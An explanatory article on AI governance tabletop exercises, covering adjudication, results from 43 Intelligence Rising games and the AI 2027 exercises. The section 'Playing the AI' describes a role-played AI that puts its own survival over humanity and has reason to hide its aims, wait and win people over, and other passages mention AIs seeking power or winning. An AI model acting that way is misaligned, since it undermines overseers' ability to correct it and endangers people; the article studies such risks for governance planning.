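# Tabletop exercises and role-play games that tested AI governance goals

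## What is an AI governance tabletop exercise, and what can it test?

An AI governance tabletop exercise is a guided session in which people take roles, such as head of state or chief executive of an AI company, and decide how to respond as a fictional situation unfolds, usually one involving very advanced AI. Organisers use these sessions to teach and to try out governance goals, which are nearer-term aims for AI policy such as securing models against theft or reaching a treaty whose parties can check on each other.

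The method comes from the military. In the 1820s the umpires of early Kriegsspiel, the Prussian war game, settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s many had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow for real operations (Epstein, 2026, *Thumb on the scale*). Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried a role-play about AI strategy in July 2017. It grew into Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race between states and companies (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*). Other groups followed with games that start from AI 2027, a published story of very fast AI progress, and with the "Day After AGI" crisis exercises that the US research organisation RAND runs for officials. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can; definitions differ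 between exercises.) Most of what outsiders know about these exercises comes from their designers, who often report on only a handful of runs (a run is one group playing the game once).

### One turn, step by step

In an invented example, it is 2029, and two companies in the same country are close to building AI that can do most of their engineers' work. The facilitator, who leads the session, reads out this starting scenario. One player is the president, another is the president's security adviser, and two more run the companies. Each turn stands for six months.

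The players first talk and bargain. The president wants a rule that no company may train a model above a certain size without a permit, and one of the chief executives calls this sensible. Then everyone commits to an action. The president announces the rule in public. The same chief executive passes the facilitator a private note ordering an immediate training run above the limit, in a rented data centre abroad and under a subsidiary's name.

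The facilitator now has to decide whether the legislature passes the rule and whether the government discovers the training run. Deciding the result of a player's action is called adjudication. The facilitator might give the rule a 60 per cent chance and discovery a 25 per cent chance, then roll a twenty-sided die for each. The rule needs a 9 or higher and passes with a 13, but the training run stays secret because the second roll is an 11 and discovery needs at least a 16. The facilitator opens the next turn by announcing that the new licensing office has received its first application, from the other company. The president, believing that licensing works, goes on to negotiate with foreign governments. The secret comes out only in the debrief, the discussion after play has ended.

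Another facilitator might think that electricity use and satellite pictures would reveal such a site, and give discovery a 50% chance. The target is then 11, the same roll catches the company, and the players draw the opposite conclusion about licensing. For this reason, Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whom Epstein cites, argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player in any game and that analysts should study the adjudicator's behaviour as they study everyone else's.

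Designers can give the adjudicator more or less discretion. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules decide the outcome. In free adjudication, the adjudicator decides using professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give a result that the lead adjudicator may change. A panel can also decide by having every member write down the odds independently, revealing them all at once, and using the median. Fixed rules reduce bias, but they also reduce the flexibility needed when players try things the designers never thought of.

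Epstein measured how much the choice matters, using AI judges and 378 scripted player actions from nine games. Each judge ruled on the same actions twice, with the die rolls held fixed. The second ruling changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when the judge could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number itself. The experiment did not include human facilitators, who could be more or less consistent than the AI judges. It also did not test whether the rulings were correct.

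### Discussion exercises and games

Many exercises have no adjudication. In a decision game, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it, the facilitator presents a situation and the players say what they would do and why, but their answers don't affect what happens next. A session takes an hour or two. RAND uses a similar format. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour meeting with two turns. The organisers write the second turn in advance, and it usually brings worse news. Notetakers record which information, capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

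In a wargame, by contrast, opposing players make decisions that change what happens next, whether or not the subject is war. Intelligence Rising and the licensing example both work this way. The largest wargames last for days and can take a year or more to plan. People use "tabletop exercise" for both discussions and smaller wargames, so a reader of an after-action report (the organisers' written account of a session) has to check whether the players' decisions changed what happened next.

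It also helps to know what the organisers were after. Elizabeth Bartels, who has co-directed RAND's Center for Gaming, divides policy games into four kinds, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. Applied to licensing, they look like this:

- System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. Regulators, engineers and intelligence officers play the turn above, and the organisers note what each of them expects the others to do.
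- Alternative conditions games put players into different versions of the same situation. Some groups have inspectors inside the data centres and others do not.
- Innovation games are for finding options that break with current policy. The players learn at the start that a company has already got round the licensing rule, and have to come up with something else.
- Evaluation games compare what players do with a standard of what they ought to do, for instance whether the president's team checked on the companies before relying on their promises abroad.

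Using an exercise to compare conditions takes the most discipline. *Wargames as Data* (2023) uses the International Crisis War Game as its example. Players with nuclear and cyber expertise form a national security cabinet and handle a crisis for three hours, while the researchers vary parts of the scenario between teams and measure what the teams do with nuclear weapons. The countries are fictional because players tend to caricature real ones. *Wargames as Data* presents this as a trade-off between analytical usefulness, realism and engaging play, in which the designers prioritized analytical usefulness. The Project on Nuclear Gaming instead made more than one version of its game. Its board game has strict rules and produces better quantitative data, while a tabletop version for elite players has a control team as judge and allows freer discussion.

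Intelligence Rising and RAND's simulated crises both use real countries and give players wide freedom in what they propose. This suits exploring a system but makes runs hard to compare, because two groups seldom face the same choice in the same circumstances. All four of Bartels's kinds of game also assume that someone is collecting evidence, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game. A designer who wants players to feel the danger of a race has good reason to build that danger into the game, and anyone who later searches the records for findings will see it repeatedly.

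### Three ways for a goal to survive

A claim that licensing "survived" the exercise could mean that players asked for it, that they adopted it, or that it was effective.

A discussion exercise can only show the first. That is still useful when the players have held the offices they are playing, because it shows what experienced officials would try to use and what they think they lack. But players don't give up money, votes or a lead over a rival by asking for something or agreeing to it, and the crisis in the scenario strongly prompts the request.

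A game can test whether players would adopt a goal only if they have other options and must give something up to choose it. The first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising allowed each team two policy actions a turn, so a government that used one on licensing had to leave something else undone. Other players must also be able to refuse, because otherwise one team could secure an international agreement just by wanting it. If players adopt a goal under these conditions, that is evidence that they will sometimes choose it over other things they want. It doesn't show that the goal does any good, since the president in the example adopted licensing and the company trained its model anyway.

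A goal is effective if it improves the game's ending, as judged by the facilitator. To test this, organisers need to play games through to an ending and compare runs with and without the goal. However, groups that sign a treaty may be more cooperative from the start, and their runs might have ended well without one. The facilitator also affects the ending by deciding what inspections find and whether an AI system turns out to be safe. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) acknowledges that results in the early, unstructured AI role-plays depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". For example, a facilitator who believes that inspections work will decide that inspectors catch cheats. A good ending therefore shows that a policy works in the world as the facilitator understands it, which is useful if the facilitator understands it well but falls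 well short of a test of the policy.

### Playing a policy against people who want it to fail

A writer could tell the licensing story alone, but would have to decide how the company responds. The writer would probably pick a response that the people who drafted the rule had already considered.

In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), Edward Parson, an environmental policy scholar then at Harvard, explains why this is a serious weakness. A policy's consequences depend on how others respond, unless the person choosing it is an omnipotent dictator. Nobody can assess a stricter American fuel economy standard without considering how carmakers would respond, or an American carbon tax without considering OPEC's response. An analyst can project the reactions of many actors in ordinary markets without thinking strategically, but this doesn't work when the actors are few and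 large. Advanced AI is in the hands of a few large companies and states. Volko Ruhnke, who came to game design from intelligence work, likewise attributes the difficulty of strategy more to the outcomes that many interacting strategies produce than to the parts of any one plan.

In a game, one player represents the company and has a goal, a private channel to the facilitator and a reason to look for loopholes in the rule. This player may quickly find one that the rule's drafters missed. Avin and colleagues take from Parson three conditions that make role-play suitable, and AI governance meets them all: outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, nobody has a full list of the options, and many complex organisations may have to work together.

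But the opposition is only as good as the person playing it. Someone who has never worked at an AI company may not know how a company would hide a training run. And when all the players advise the same president, as in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues report, no player is assigned to defeat the plan.

### What a game can establish

According to a 2007 blog summary, Parson's 1996 book chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?" considered four uses of games. He thought games unsuitable for most experiments, because nobody can repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He doubted that they could teach decision makers the essence of a problem, since the designers would have to understand it better than the decision makers do. He saw promise in using games to combine technical and political knowledge, which few people had tried. He found that most of their value so far had come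 from new ideas and insights.

A single run can show that a sequence of events is possible. If players go from a licensing rule to a secret training run and then to a broken treaty, and people who know the field find each player's reasons believable, planners should have an answer to that sequence. Games also reveal obstacles. Parson reports that in a 1990 simulation of a reorganised British health service, budget pressure led the new purchasers of care to push hospitals towards lower quality, and the planners saw that they had to negotiate measures of quality beforehand. In a RAND game about space, described on the defence policy site War on the Rocks, players took actions purely to signal their intentions. The designers had left signalling out of their model, so they added it.

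An exercise can also help experts find out exactly where they disagree. Playing opposed roles makes them spell out their assumptions, and writing down their probability estimates before any discussion shows how far apart they are. If one expert puts the chance of discovering a secret data centre at 10 per cent and another at 80, the organisers learn about that disagreement regardless of which outcome the die roll produces.

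A game cannot show how likely an outcome is in the real world. Suppose a treaty collapses in three runs out of four. Even if the four groups were a random sample of everyone who might play, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of collapse would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. That rate would also be specific to this game, scenario and facilitator. More runs would narrow the interval but would not show whether the rate holds elsewhere, particularly when the same few people design the game, lead it and write it up. Parson therefore rules out prediction and hypothesis testing as aims. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, also says that wargames do not predict outcomes, and that they are useful for explaining how and why an outcome came about.

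Some evidence does suggest that role-play can predict what people will do in a conflict better than unaided judgement. Green, Graefe and Armstrong, whom Avin and colleagues cite, asked people to forecast decisions in real conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when told to imagine themselves in the other side's place. Groups who took the roles and interacted came much closer to the actual decisions. However, the researchers could check these forecasts against real decisions, which nobody can yet do for a treaty on superhuman AI.

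Wargamers disagree about what standard of proof to apply. Many professionals call their work an art that nobody can evaluate systematically, while some international relations scholars want to hold it to the standards of experiments. David Banks, in *wargaming research*, objects that the experimental standard removes most of what makes games distinctive. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels advises matching the question to the expected answer. A broad question tends to produce topics for later analysis, and a focused one tends to produce more specific hypotheses. Either result has to be checked by other methods after the game.

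Players and sponsors easily forget this, because the game was vivid and they saw it first-hand. Parson gives two examples of the possible consequences. Rigged Japanese naval war games before the battle of Midway misled senior commanders into authorising it. The director of a US Air Force game concluded from it that the United States could force concessions from the Soviet Union by using nuclear weapons selectively on military targets, without setting off a general nuclear war.

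## What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising?

Intelligence Rising grew out of a three-player role-play held in Oxford in July 2017. The players were Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, of the Future of Humanity Institute. According to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*, the session "did not end well". Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher then spent two years trying the idea on other groups.

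By early 2020 Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events, most of them free-form, with 3 to 70 people. In the free-form games the players picked their own roles and could try whatever they liked, and the facilitator decided what happened as a result. The designers wanted play to be realistic without being timid, so they suggested that players give about one in ten of their actions only a 10 per cent chance of happening. One game had three players, who acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a public that was mostly content thanks to universal basic income, and an AGI whose safety was in dispute, with confidence that it was safe ranging from 25 to 75 per cent.

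These games varied too much for the designers to see patterns in them, but they noticed that teams which could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it directly had little to do and hardly affected the ending. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019, the designers wrote a tabletop version with fixed rules and only four organisations: the US and Chinese governments, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. A second workshop followed in February 2020, and then the pandemic forced the game online.

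The online version, which the team began testing in April 2020, ran on shared slides and the chat service Discord. It had a simpler chart of technologies, written conditions for winning and losing, and a list of "concerns", meaning harms that AI products cause unless somebody deals with them. Groups started meeting in person again in 2022 but kept the digital materials. Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that online players tend to lose interest or answer emails. The facilitators also found people more inventive in person, though they don't think the setting directly changed the stories.

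### How a turn works

Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the United States, China, an American company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese company (Tencent or Baidu). A game has four to six turns, each representing two years and taking about half an hour, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers' briefing slides for players.

Every team has a budget and three kinds of power. Hard power is military force. Soft power is influence, which a team can use to attract researchers, shape public opinion or pass laws. Cyber power is for hacking other teams and keeping them out. Teams also have "AI talent", a score that covers researchers, data and computing power together. A turn then goes like this:

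1. The teams negotiate, in the open or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. These can be anything the players think of, from a new law to a naval blockade, but at least one of the two must be public.
3. Each team assigns all its AI talent to research or to new products and capabilities. It can keep this secret as well.
4. Once every team has committed, without knowing what the others chose, the facilitator resolves all the moves together. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action and counts a 5 or a 6 as a success. Teams that moved in secret get their results privately.
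5. The facilitator updates the scores and tells the players what has happened in the world.

In the 2019 version, each point of talent a team put into a research project added one die. Each die had a one in three chance of success. If one success was enough, two dice succeeded 56 per cent of the time and four dice 80 per cent, so the richest lab was likely but not certain to succeed.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart that shows which advances a team needs before it can attempt the next. In the online version, one lane covers language and world modelling, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. A team that researches a general language model at the first level gains a point of talent. It can then develop a product worth a point of budget, or an automated propaganda capability worth a point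 of soft power. Teams that succeed early therefore have more resources for later work. Safety research is also on the tree and draws on the same talent.

The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI, which has effects on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution. One form is AGI, which in this game means a system that acts on its own in pursuit of goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), the researcher Eric Drexler's alternative, in which many specialised systems share the work.

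The game also tracks global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and falls when concerns accumulate or teams attack each other. The United States holds an election every second turn. The facilitator decides the result by rolling a die, after taking into account factors such as unemployment, the economy and foreign interference.

A team wins if its budget or one of its powers stays at least 3 points above everyone else's for a full turn, or if it safely develops radically transformative AI. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if a team develops such AI without enough safety measures. The facilitator uses a safety roll to decide whether the measures were enough. Often more than one team reaches this level of AI on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and everyone loses if any roll fails. If three teams each had a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed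 only about half the time.

The game also has an optional rule for treaties, called the defection check. After the teams sign an agreement on AI, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is easier if the players put little effort into verification, for example because they signed the treaty in a hurry.

### One game, as its players told it

Several players of an online game led by Gruetzemacher later described what they had done and why. The US team spent six years of game time on an international safety agreement, which the players called the Singapore Agreement after the voice channel where they negotiated it. The United States would police research on new AI capabilities at Alphabet, and China would do the same at Tencent, while safety research would be free for all. The early text did not provide for an arbiter or guarantee the governments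 oversight. It also left out the companies that nobody was playing, and the facilitator had those companies continue their research.

China's player, who had played before, had been putting resources into secret moves since the first turn and was now close to winning on cyber power. By then, the US player's priority was preventing a Chinese victory, so they agreed to let Alphabet research autonomous cyber weapons without interference. Alphabet's player instead pursued human-level decision making, the last research step before AGI. They did this openly, partly because they were confused about how secret moves worked. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, and the United States, under a newly elected president, retaliated with nuclear weapons. China still prevailed. It spent years checking the safety of its CAIS before deploying it fully, passed the safety roll and set up a world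 government that it led.

The US player later wrote that they had about two minutes to react to Alphabet's move and had already used both of their actions for the turn. Throughout the game, they had wavered between acting as a real administration would and acting as an altruist who had ended up in government. They also objected that the rules did not reward the cooperation the United States had started with, because either one team wins or everyone loses. China's player admitted to leaving a no-hacking clause out of a redrafted treaty, which the US player then signed without noticing the omission.

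### Who played, and where the findings come from

Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their study of Intelligence Rising in the journal *Futures* in 2025. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Avin led 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. All three helped design the game and co-wrote the study.

The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not led any games. He prepared a summary for each facilitator from their own records. Each facilitator then answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies kept coming back, and how running the game had changed their own views. Saeri then led a discussion in which the three facilitators sorted the answers into groups on a virtual whiteboard.

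The facilitators had filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and had written reports to clients for about a quarter. The rest of the evidence comes from their memories, some nearly four years old. This is probably why the study mostly describes frequency with phrases such as "in quite a few games" instead of numbers. The facilitators had also shared their experiences with each other throughout, and they say their reflections are not independent, so agreement among all three is closer to one well-informed opinion than to three.

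Five of the 43 games were played at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI risk, and each had 20 to 60 players. Existing groups booked the other 38, usually for 8 to 12 people. The largest categories were think tanks and other non-governmental organisations (7), university courses (7), student groups (6) and training courses outside universities (6). AI companies booked four games and insurers booked two. There is no separate category for governments. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China. In at least 25 games, most players worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. So most of the people who played presidents and ministers knew a good deal about AI, but there is little evidence that they knew how a president's office works.

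### Governments fell behind, and companies promised safety

In most games, companies moved faster than governments could plan. Government teams struggled to come up with useful regulation, and what they passed usually addressed the previous problem. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large amounts of work or nearing radically transformative AI. The facilitators say this slowness nearly always lowered global stability. In their example, the stability score falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn four, about eight years in. The designers had set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding is that players rarely did, even though many of them knew the field.

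In some games, a government took strong steps on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other aims. AI decided a US presidential election in only a few games, and only late in the game. Before an election, the American team sometimes used its actions solely to try to win it.

A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually upset any agreements the United States had made, and the facilitators found that these games tended to end badly. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. But the damage depended on how the players portrayed the new president, so the finding reflects their view of American politics as much as it does AI policy. The facilitators saw that even US citizens were not good at switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

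The company teams talked about safety a lot. They lobbied both governments about it and tried to get them to pay for the research, but put most of their own talent into getting ahead. When they got close to the top level, they hurriedly funded whatever safety work was missing. American companies deceived their own government much more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. In one example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing them in secret.

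Gruetzemacher and colleagues take the deception as a reason to work on rigorous audits of the companies, but players rarely made audits a priority. An audit takes up one of the two actions in a turn, and something else was always more urgent. Hardly anyone tried audits, so the games don't show whether they would have caught the cheats.

### Theft, blocs and attacks by the side that is behind

The facilitators count the theft of model weights or research secrets among the most common events in all their games. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research late in the game while the other led in cyber power. A theft on the final turn could then wipe out a lead built over the whole session, and it often surprised victims who had never thought about security. Some teams pooled their cyber power to defend a laboratory, which helped, but the defence could still fail on a bad dice roll. The facilitators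 judge that failing to protect these secrets is one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race.

That supports security as a governance goal more clearly than most of the games' other results do, though mainly by showing what happened to teams that neglected it. Good security in this game means having more points and a lucky roll, so the results cannot show which protections to buy.

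Military build-ups were less destabilising than cyber build-ups. The facilitators suggest this could be because everyone sees an army grow, whereas a team can build up cyber power in private. Players also seemed to feel that a hack broke fewer norms than an invasion.

The teams almost always lined up by country. The players of China and its company tended to sit at the same table and plan their moves together, though nobody had told them to. The American government had to bargain for its companies' help, for instance by offering light regulation. Towards the end of a game, governments often tried to take over their companies or form partnerships with them. Full nationalisation was far easier for China, partly because the facilitators required American attempts to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts. American partnerships commonly left the final decision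 to deploy with the company.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation, especially together with international agreements, gave the best chance of a win. They recommend that the US government prepare the legal options now, with safeguards, so that no president has to improvise them. Their conclusion rests on a small number of games, and in some of those the agreements still failed.

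In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. In the study's example, China and Tencent launch a joint cyber operation against Alphabet's research. The trailing bloc could also use military force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, featured regularly. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's moves against the island, and Chinese forces took over the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. That set the American companies back significantly but didn't end the race.

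According to the facilitators, military conflict never improved a game's ending. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to rush deployment. All three say they have become more worried about a war over AI since they started running the game.

### Few treaties, and frequent cheating

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. In those games, at least one party with a lot of research capacity usually cheated, after the facilitator had asked each party whether it wanted to. A defection rate can't be calculated, because there were so few agreements and no count of them was published. But the games do show that well-informed players often broke agreements they had negotiated themselves when offered a way to do it secretly.

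More often, negotiations began only in the last turns, when one side was about to win. Under that pressure the two governments usually failed to find terms that suited both, and hasty agreements often led to cheating and conflict within minutes. The facilitators think the best chance lies in recognising the problem early, building trust over years and only then signing a treaty with strict verification of both states and companies. Avin and colleagues had also found in the first structured games that cooperation came more easily when it began early, when the players already leaned towards it, or when an accident or a dangerous new technology gave everyone a common fear.

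Even when nobody broke a treaty, the facilitator typically rolled a die at the end to settle the outcome, because people might still not know how to make the system safe.

### Pausing early, and refusing to wait at the end

Players who paused AI development before the top technology level often got a better ending. The pause gave them time to check that the AI was safe before capabilities advanced much further, and the facilitators say it often prevented a catastrophe. They add that such caution is perhaps less realistic than the rest of what they saw in the games.

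Every team that had radically transformative AI ready to deploy went ahead. In almost all the games, the facilitator directly asked that team whether it wanted to delay because of safety concerns, and none did. Many of these players had backgrounds in which AI safety was a familiar concern, and in almost every game at least one team had championed safety.

The timing of the two decisions probably accounts for much of the difference. A group that pauses early does so while nobody is about to win. At the end, a rival may be ready to deploy in the same turn, so that waiting only lets someone else's less careful system go first, and the players also know that the session is nearly over. In the Singapore Agreement game China did take years to check its system, but by then it had no serious rival left. (Either that game is not among the 43, or the facilitators don't count planned checks as a delay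 over an imminent danger.)

These games offer no evidence that it would help for a company to promise to stop at the last moment if its system then looks unsafe. Limits that took effect well before that point did better, but it is hard to say how much better, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many groups paused, and groups that agree on a pause may be more cooperative to begin with.

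### Guaranteeing each state's autonomy

The facilitators' most unusual conclusion is that a safe AI can still threaten the losing side. They repeatedly saw careful safety work wasted because a state that was behind started a war. The attacker feared that the winner would use its AI to make its own values and dominance permanent, which a perfectly safe system would do at least as well as a faulty one. Players representing the Chinese government generally took safety at least as seriously as those representing the American government, but this did not reassure the other side.

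Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore came to think that a good ending often requires an agreement, made before anyone has radically transformative AI, that democratic and non-democratic states will both keep their autonomy afterwards. With such a guarantee, a government that is about to lose the race does not have to attack to survive. The three facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as committed to Western values, say they became more willing over the years to accept a Chinese victory, especially under such an agreement. They consider a Chinese victory far better than a global catastrophe.

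The facilitators acknowledge that if China promised to let Western states develop their own AI systems even after it had built the most powerful technology in history, it would be hard to hold China to that promise. They say the parties would have to build the guarantee into the AI systems themselves and let each other check during development that it is there. Each side would have to open its most sensitive national security projects to a rival, to a degree that no states have accepted before.

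The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy covers. If Western states may only use a Chinese system, and that system follows Chinese censorship rules, their autonomy is doubtful. Some governments also have aims that this kind of agreement would rule out, such as Russia's annexations or China's claim to Taiwan.

The case for the guarantee comes mostly from games that went wrong without one. The facilitators saw the fear, heard players use it to justify their attacks, and inferred that a guarantee would have removed it. They do not report a set of games in which players signed such a guarantee and the side that was behind then chose not to attack. The idea would be worth testing in a game where some groups start with the guarantee and others don't.

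### The policy tree and the survey of players

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to the game, a set of ready-made policies drawn from recent research on governing the most advanced AI. This could greatly affect how to interpret the finding that government teams lack ideas, because if players who can choose from these policies still react late, a shortage of ideas was not the main problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded all policy-tree games from their study, and the designers do not seem to have published results from them since.

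The evidence on how the game affected players is also limited to what facilitators noticed during play and in conversations afterwards. CSER describes surveys before and after the game and promises a series of publications, and the *Futures* study refers to separate research with surveys and interviews, but those results have not yet appeared. The facilitators think that large changes of mind are possible, that many players left with more humility about planning, and that the game made it acceptable to discuss very powerful AI in professional settings where the subject had seemed too speculative. They also noticed that players particularly resisted the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to control the future.

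Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that has run Intelligence Rising since 2022, has worked with Google DeepMind on a second game, about how AI may change science and society. *Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, reports that more than 250 people have played Intelligence Rising, including people from governments, whom the study does not mention. According to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), the two organisations and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented the new game in London in June 2026 as a way to try out the next five years of AI in science.

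## What happened in the tabletop exercises built around AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project's exercise begins less than a year before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, whereas a game of Intelligence Rising covers eight to twelve years. The project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published a detailed story called AI 2027, which the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote in a livelier style. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows about two months behind. OpenBrain then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may have aims of its own. Humans go extinct in one of the story's two endings. In the other,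 they survive, but a few people hold power that nobody can take back.

The authors have changed their forecasts several times since then, in both directions. They mostly forecast the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), these had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, shortened the forecasts slightly again. It estimates that real progress has gone 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story. At 75 per cent of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months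 after a similar milestone in AI 2027. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The story was less accurate about Chinese politics, since it has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and the authors had seen no sign of this.

### Which came first, the games or the story?

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario. The project wrote the story through to an ending, scrapped it and started again. After publication, the story also supplied the opening situation for further exercises. The project's *About Us* page puts the total at more than 30 runs. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

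Other groups have borrowed the format or the setting. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes running the exercise once unchanged before rewriting it to focus on animal welfare. Contrary Research built a game for a retreat, set in a similar world, with an AI game master and no dice.

This history makes it hard to use the games to test the scenario. If players in the early exercises kept stealing model weights, the authors would have had a reason to put a theft in the story, and every later group would start with the theft already done. A later run that resembles AI 2027 therefore adds little support for it. Runs that depart from the story are more informative, because the players diverged from it despite a starting point that favored it.

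### How the exercise works

The standard version takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 people. The scenario opens in April 2027. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI better than the company's best programmers. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy, and research is speeding up on both sides.

The project team chose this date because it is the last point in the story where they consider their prediction anything like robust. They think it unlikely that a government will intervene heavily before research engineering is automated, or that any AI company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, and they would rather see what people do than guess. Security and regulation have already failed when the exercise begins, so it can't test whether better security or earlier regulation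 would have prevented the crisis.

The players take roles such as the US president, the president's chief of staff, the Chinese leadership, the leading AI companies and Europe. One person may play the AI safety community, and another plays the AI. Each round lasts about half an hour and represents a few months. The AI becomes more capable over that time, at the pace AI 2027 forecasts. The players bargain and act as their characters, and a facilitator from the project decides what happens.

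The AI player's goals are set by a draw and may match what people want, conflict with it, or mix the two. This lets a series of games try many possible goals, while the written story had to settle on one. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors picked what seemed most likely for the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, but then had to fill in details that were each improbable. For example, they decided that their AIs would come to value for their own sake things that help with almost any goal, such as power and resources. Lifland recalls giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The draw still reflects the organisers' view of how likely each kind of goal is.

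The facilitator's rulings bother some players. One wanted to trust the simulation to respond accurately to inventive strategies, but felt that everything depended on how quickly the facilitator could improvise rulings. The same player thought they had learned about as much from more than six hours of the exercise as from an hour and a half of another AI game with a similar format.

If 12 players each have one plan in a half-hour round, and the facilitator spends half of the round deciding results, each plan gets 75 seconds, including any secret ones. In that time a facilitator can do little more than apply their existing view of the world, and in these exercises the facilitator comes from the team behind the scenario.

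### Playing the AI

In June 2025, Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* described a session with a dozen people in which he played the AI. The project thanks him for reviewing AI 2027, so he already knew the material. He began by rolling dice to determine his character's values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity whenever the two conflicted.

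Adler's character became more capable every round, including at training still more powerful systems, but Adler himself did not. He points out that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than any of his. Unless the facilitator compensates, the superintelligence in the game is about as dangerous as one thoughtful person with a lot of computers. The facilitator can let the AI's plans work better than they realistically would, but then the AI's success depends on how much the facilitator allows for abilities that nobody at the table has.

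A human playing the AI adds something that a fixed list of AI behaviours would not, because the player has a reason to hide what the AI wants, to wait, and to look for people to win over. Safety plans often assume that an AI will either behave well or misbehave visibly, but a player in Adler's position has no reason to do either.

### How the runs ended

Most runs end with someone building superintelligence. In some of these, governments hardly react and power passes to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some runs and not in others. According to the AI Futures Project, there are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have escalated to a third world war. The project gives no counts for these outcomes.

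The starting conditions explain part of this. More hacking is very likely when the game begins just after a major theft, with two powers running copies of the same system. Superintelligence is also close enough that it arrives unless the players organise to stop it. The passive governments are more interesting, because they have strong reasons to act. Government teams in Intelligence Rising were also slow, but the danger in that game built up over years of game time. In the AI 2027 exercises, the president learns at the outset that a company has automated programming and that China has the model's weights, yet some presidents still leave matters to the company.

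### A worried America and a worried China

One player has described two variants of the exercise that come unusually close to a comparison. In each, one government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the player expects the real one to be, while the other characters were meant to act as their real counterparts probably would.

In the first variant, the US was the worried government, and it proposed an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, would not back it because they feared opposing Washington. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

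In the second variant, "Optimal China", China's leaders considered both the risk of extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. They tried to get a treaty to pause AI but couldn't persuade the United States to join, and this time the AIs won easily.

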